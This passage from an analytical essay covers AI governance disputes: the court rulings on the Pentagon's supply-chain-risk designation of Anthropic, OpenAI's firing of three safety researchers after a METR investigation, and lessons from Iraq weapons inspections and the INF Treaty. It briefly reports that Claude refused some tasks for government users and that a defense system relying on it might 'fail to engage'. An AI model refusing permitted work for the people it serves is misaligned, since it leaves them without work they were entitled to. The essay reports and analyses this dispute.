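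The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, expressing concern about forcing the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). On 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation for a 2–1 majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

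Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives don't matter, though he had "no reason to doubt" that they were noble, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. It also noted that Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and that the parties had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably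 worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The table compares the rulings, drawing partly on the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| Question | Judge Lin, on Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
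| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes; the Pentagon had used Claude on the same terms for a year, so nothing was urgent | No; a chance to object afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly |
| Would milder measures have worked? | The Pentagon gave no sign of having considered any | The Pentagon could choose a "clean break" over reviewing each use of Claude |

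The wording of the two laws explains the disagreement about intent, but not the one about the Pentagon's motive. The views on motive can be partly reconciled, because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, and a dispute over contract terms doesn't explain those bans well. The evidence on the rest is mixed. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it cites Anthropic's behavior in the press as a reason its risk had grown. On the other side, the majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any retaliation.

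Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read, like the words around it, to mean something deceptive. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. The National Law Review makes a similar point, that an ordinary software supplier might count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying or if it sends out updates.

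The argument for the Pentagon's position is that uncertainty is dangerous whatever causes it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to what happens when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to change suppliers, but a weaker one for a designation that also stops other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

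The majority's reasoning also discourages suppliers from building limits into their models, because the court called that manipulation. A careful supplier would still want to build them in, since a limit that exists only in the contract depends on the customer keeping its word. A supplier can reduce the risk of such a finding by listing every refusal it has trained into the model and letting the customer test for each one before delivery.

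On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision on rehearing has been reported. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling protects the contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

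### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

OpenAI allowed METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026 and made Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, its main technical contact. Around the start of October, it fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing company secrets. Wang says the reason she heard was her access to an executive's email. She had needed the access for earlier work and had asked the company to remove it, and she says she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All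 three believe OpenAI was really punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found more than their public letter described, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

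*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, traces the investigation to an article The Information published on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of being the source. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyze records of the attack, and Korbak had exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal. Investigators asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their Signal chats used disappearing messages. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material.

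Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company has good reason to investigate when the design of its newest model appears in the press, and disappearing messages destroy evidence that could clear an innocent employee. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information the three mishandled. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and Balesni says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. It is also odd that OpenAI's own contact for the investigation misunderstood the policies if they were as clear as OpenAI maintains.

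The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations "so that no one has to guess", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A clause in the agreement with METR could have done that before the investigation started:

> Employees on the attached list may discuss the incident with the verifier's listed staff and contractors without asking permission each time. They will use a channel that both parties can access and that keeps every message for two years. They may share anything relevant except the design of unreleased models. An employee who is unsure may ask a named officer, who will answer in writing within one working day. The developer will not discipline anyone for a communication that this clause allows. If it disciplines someone over contact with the verifier, it will give that person written reasons and send a copy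 to the independent board committee within seven days.

This would have settled whether Korbak could use Signal, whether Greenblatt counted as part of METR's team, and whether model designs were off limits, but not who leaked to The Information or whether Wang misused an inbox. It couldn't have revealed a hidden motive, though written reasons would have given the committee something to check. Anthropic, which encourages its staff to talk to METR, has adopted part of this approach.

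The dismissals may already have made verification harder. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He isn't a neutral witness, but an employee who saw three people lose their jobs without a public explanation could reasonably decide to say less.

### Inspectors in Iraq and missiles in Europe

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them. Iraq obstructed the inspectors and hid a biological weapons program until 1995. It also accused the inspectors of spying for the United States and expelled the Americans among them in late 1997.

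The accusation was partly true. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, a day after their chairman reported that Iraq wasn't cooperating. American and British bombing began within hours of their departure. Iraq didn't let any UN weapons inspectors back under this mandate for nearly four years.

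The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraq's oil revenue. Its inspections began in November 2002 and had found no banned stockpiles by March 2003, although questions about old weapons remained open. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. American leaders had treated Iraq's long record of obstruction as a sign that it still had banned weapons, but American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years before.

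The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 failed differently. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side inspected the other's sites. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles too. Both disputes were about facts, namely how far a missile could fly and what a launcher could fire. But neither side had the right to inspect anymore, and the treaty's commission was only a forum for the member governments, so no neutral body could rule on the facts. In January 2019 Russia displayed the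 missile's launch canister in Moscow. American officials stayed away because looking at a canister doesn't reveal a missile's range. Both countries suspended the treaty the next month, and it ended in August. Sixteen days later, the United States test-fired a cruise missile from the ground, using the same family of launcher that Russia had complained about.

Iraq could challenge the inspectors' legitimacy because they had given it a real grievance. The parties to the INF Treaty agreed on the rule but had let their means of checking compliance lapse. An AI agreement could fail in either of these ways.

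### Safeguards and their limits

A neutral fact-finder would have helped in both cases, and in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An engineer with a security clearance whom both sides trusted could probably have determined within days whether Anthropic could change Claude after delivery. The agreement should name that person in advance, because once a dispute begins each side will suspect the other's candidates. UNMOVIC's pay arrangement is also worth copying, since Iraq's oil paid for the inspectors but Iraq didn't decide who got the money. But a neutral finding can't settle whether a company may restrict an army, and it can't restrain a party that has already decided to act, as the invasion of Iraq showed.

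Whoever establishes the facts should have no part in deciding the penalty. Michael negotiated with Anthropic, lost patience with it and then wrote the assessment of how dangerous it was. The Pentagon's own rules assign such assessments to its under secretary for intelligence. An agreement can require that the fact-finder took no part in the negotiations, finishes before anyone imposes a penalty, and gives the other side ten days to respond. In an emergency, a party could suspend the disputed activity for two weeks while the fact-finder works. These terms don't stop officials from choosing a fact-finder they expect to agree with them, and they can't protect an inspector when any report might start a war.

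The agreement could also limit both sides' remedies to ending the contract and recovering their losses. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, but the company's finance chief estimated that the government's measures could cost it between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, so the punishment may have been many times larger than the deal. However, a government usually can't sign away powers that Congress has given it for national security, and a contract can't stop a president from posting an order online. A more realistic clause would require the government to try the contract's remedies first and explain in writing why they weren't enough. Congress could do more by passing the ban on designations like Anthropic's in its pending defense bill.

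Protected channels for staff, like the one drafted above for OpenAI, make it harder for a developer to weaken a verifier by frightening the employees the verifier needs to talk to. A manager can still find another reason to dismiss someone who uses the channel, or quietly pass them over for promotion. The channels also make it slightly easier for a dishonest employee to leak. Keeping every message reduces that risk, but it may discourage the nervous employees the channels are supposed to protect.

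Continued performance means that both sides keep their promises for a fixed period while they argue. The Pentagon partly accepted this by giving itself six months to replace Claude. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't cooperate, which a transition clause would have made unnecessary. Inspection should continue too. The INF Treaty suggests that the right to inspect should last as long as the promise it is used to check. Continued performance can't stop a determined party from leaving, and it is the wrong rule when the disputed act is dangerous. If a supplier has evidence that its model is misidentifying targets, the parties should stop that use before they argue about it.

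### When contesting legitimacy is justified

A party is right to object to someone's standing when the other side claims a power that nobody gave it, as Hegseth did with his ban on commercial activity. It is also right to object when a verifier uses its access for another purpose, as American intelligence did in Iraq, or when the person judging it has a stake in the outcome.

An objection to a verifier is less convincing if a party raises it only after a bad finding, or can't name any verifier it would accept. But the objection alone isn't enough to judge whether the party is complying. Iraq's complaint about spying by inspectors was partly correct, even though Iraq had concealed a weapons program. Its past concealment also didn't prove that it still had the weapons.

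A party with a real objection should put it in writing as soon as it learns the facts, propose a replacement or a narrower inspection, and keep doing whatever isn't in dispute. Anthropic came fairly close to this when it accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, offered to help with the transition, and challenged in court the measures that went beyond switching suppliers. OpenAI could show its evidence to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and let the committee announce whether the evidence supports the dismissals. This could strengthen OpenAI's position without requiring it to discuss its former employees in public.
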